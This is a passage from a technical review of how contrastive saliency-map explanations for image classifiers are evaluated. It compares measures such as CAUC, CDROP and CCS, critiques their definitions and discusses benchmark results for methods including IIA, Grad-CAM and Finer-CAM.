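Zhang and colleagues use a simple measure of this kind, the relative confidence drop. They mask the top pixels and subtract the fall in the foil's probability from the fall in the fact's. In the four-part example, removing the left arcs lowers p(8) from 0.98 to 0.27 and raises p(3) by the same amount, so the two changes add up to a relative confidence drop of about 1.43. Removing the right arcs gives −0.02.

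The class deviation score (CDS) comes from Wang and colleagues, who make contrastive maps by altering the image. For a target class P, it is

CDS = (fall in P's logit) / (1 + D),

where D measures how much the outputs for all the other classes changed. Across two networks and three datasets, their method scored between 5.2 and 6.0, compared with 3.2 to 4.4 for the next best. Their search lowers P's logit while holding most of the other logits steady, so it is close to optimising the score directly. They also computed the score on the altered images and not on images masked according to the heatmaps, so the results say little about the heatmaps. Elisha and colleagues object that CDS has no particular foil. For "why 8 rather than 3?", it can even penalise the right result, because a rise in the 3's score counts as an unwanted change in the other classes.

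Xie and colleagues proposed two measures with a foil, which may be one class or several. As a program deletes pixels in the order of the map, they track the contrastive score

s = p(fact) × (1 − p(foil)),

which should fall quickly. Contrastive AUC (CAUC) adds up s over the deletion steps and divides by the number of pixels in the image, so lower is better. It covers only pixels that score at least half the map's maximum, because contrastive maps contain many zeros in no meaningful order. When comparing maps, it uses the smallest such number of pixels for all of them.

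Contrastive drop (CDROP) is the total fall in s after deleting all n of a map's high-scoring pixels, divided by a penalty for marking too many:

CDROP = [s(before) − s(after)] / log₂(1 + max(n, τ)/τ),

where τ is 5 percent of the image. A map that marks 5 percent or less has a penalty of 1, and one that marks 15 percent has its score halved.

Elisha and colleagues criticise the cut-off at half the maximum because it can leave very different numbers of pixels to test, especially with the dense maps common for transformers. They also object to the multiplication, because it works poorly when the foil starts with a low probability. They say this makes CAUC misleadingly low for good maps, which is odd, because lower values are better. But a low starting probability does cause a problem. Suppose deletion lowers the fact's probability from 0.90 to 0.40 and raises the foil's from 0.01 to 0.05. Then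 s falls from 0.89 to 0.38. If the foil had stayed at 0.01, s would have fallen to 0.40, so the foil's rise barely changes s.

They prefer the difference between the two probabilities, but this hardly helps because it falls by almost the same amount in both cases, from 0.89 to 0.35 in the first and to 0.39 in the second. The margin falls from 4.5 to 2.1 in the first case but only to 3.7 in the second, so it shows the foil's rise much more clearly.

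### Matching the measure to the question

Elisha and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) sort explanations along two axes. The reference frame is either pointwise ("why husky?") or contrastive ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The granularity is either a single class or a group of classes, such as all dogs. They propose four measures, each calculated by blackening the top 10 to 90 percent of pixels in steps of 10 and taking the area under the resulting curve.

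| Measure | Example question | Quantity tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive contrastivity score (CCS) | Why sports car and not convertible? | p(A) − p(B) |
| Class group contrastivity (CGC) | Why sports car and not other cars? | Half the sum of the fall in p(A) and the average rise in the other cars |
| Pointwise group score (PGS) | Why car? | Average fall over the group |
| Contrastive group score (CGS) | Why car and not truck? | Half the sum of the average fall in cars and the average rise in trucks |

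Higher is better for all four, which makes the first one confusing. In the paper, A is the predicted class and B is the highest-scoring other class in A's group, so the example question has A as the fact and B as the foil. But CCS is defined by removing the pixels that explain "why class B is predicted over class A", which reverses those roles.

The direction of the contrast determines whether a high CCS is good. If A is the 8 and B is the 3, p(A) − p(B) starts at 0.96. The map for "3 rather than 8" ranks the right arcs first, and removing them raises the difference to 0.99. The map for "8 rather than 3" ranks the left arcs first, and removing them lowers it to −0.46. A high CCS is therefore good for the first map and bad for the second. In the published ranking, the method with the best deletion score also had the highest CCS, which suggests that the experiments followed the definition rather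 than the example question.

A second weakness of CCS is that it doesn't subtract the starting value. Removing the irrelevant middle bar leaves the difference at 0.96, almost as high as the 0.99 for the correct choice. A map of "3 rather than 8" can therefore score well by marking pixels that affect neither class.

### The benchmark

Elisha and colleagues tested five methods on two convolutional networks and five on two transformers, using photographs from ImageNet, COCO and PASCAL VOC. They count ten methods, but Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) appears in both groups. IIA extends integrated gradients to several network layers at once. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with CAUC multiplied by 1,000 and CDROP by 100.

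| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | CAUC (lower) | CDROP (higher) | CCS (higher) | PGS (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 11.4 | 3.16 | 7.85 | 25.1 | 46.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.7 | 3.29 | 8.15 | 22.6 | 42.6 |
| ScoreCAM | 14.6 | 3.22 | 8.40 | 22.1 | 41.7 |
| SHAP | 20.3 | 3.46 | 5.63 | 15.9 | 33.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.5 | 3.35 | 7.54 | 13.5 | 27.6 |

IIA came first on all four new measures for every network and dataset. It came third on CDROP. Elisha and colleagues treat this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, because IIA's maps look focused and contrastive. This reasoning assumes that IIA is the better method, which the measures are supposed to establish. Three of the paper's four authors had also helped develop IIA.

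The higher scores on PGS and CGS don't support the paper's conclusion that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because the four formulas have different ranges and their scores aren't comparable. Each group contains at least five classes, whose probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average fall in probability can't exceed 0.2 by the published formula. If the scores are percentages, a PGS of 46 is impossible under that formula, and the program may have added up the group's probabilities without averaging them.

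The group maps have a similar problem. To contrast one class with a group, Elisha and colleagues subtract the sum of the group's scores from the class's score. If these are logits, as in their Grad-CAM example, a feature that adds the same amount to every class's score gets a negative value whenever the group has two or more classes. Subtracting the average would give it zero.

### Do contrastive maps win on contrastive measures?

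The benchmark can't show whether the map changes with the class, because Elisha and colleagues adapted every method to each question and didn't include ordinary pointwise maps for comparison. Xie and colleagues included these maps in their evaluation on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows their results for ResNet50 with two ways of making the underlying maps, on the same scales as before.

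| Map | CAUC, Grad-CAM | CAUC, RISE | CDROP, Grad-CAM | CDROP, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 7.54 | 5.18 | 6.84 | 8.19 |
| Minus the map of all other top classes | 7.19 | 4.65 | 7.01 | 8.35 |
| Times the inverse of that map (SCOUT) | 7.68 | 4.96 | 5.22 | 7.01 |
| CWOX, in two stages | 5.78 | 4.08 | 8.21 | 8.97 |

CWOX did clearly best, plain subtraction brought a small gain, and SCOUT did worse than the pointwise maps in three of the four columns. A contrastive design therefore does not guarantee better results. The test suited CWOX best because the foils were the other classes in the same group of easily confused labels, and CWOX's second stage subtracts those same classes.

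Zhang and colleagues' results show how much the foil matters. Their method, Finer-CAM, computes Grad-CAM on the fact's logit minus 0.6 times the logit of a similar class, and normally averages the result over three such classes. They tested it on photographs of 525 bird species by masking the top 5 percent of pixels and measuring the relative confidence drop, which compares the fact with its closest rival. This drop was 0.174 with ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.192 with Finer-CAM, while the ordinary deletion scores were nearly equal, at 0.079 and 0.076. With a single foil, the relative drop was 0.198 for the second most probable class, 0.178 for the third and 0.174 for the fourth. Contrasting with the fourth class, a more distant rival, thus gave no improvement over ordinary Grad-CAM.
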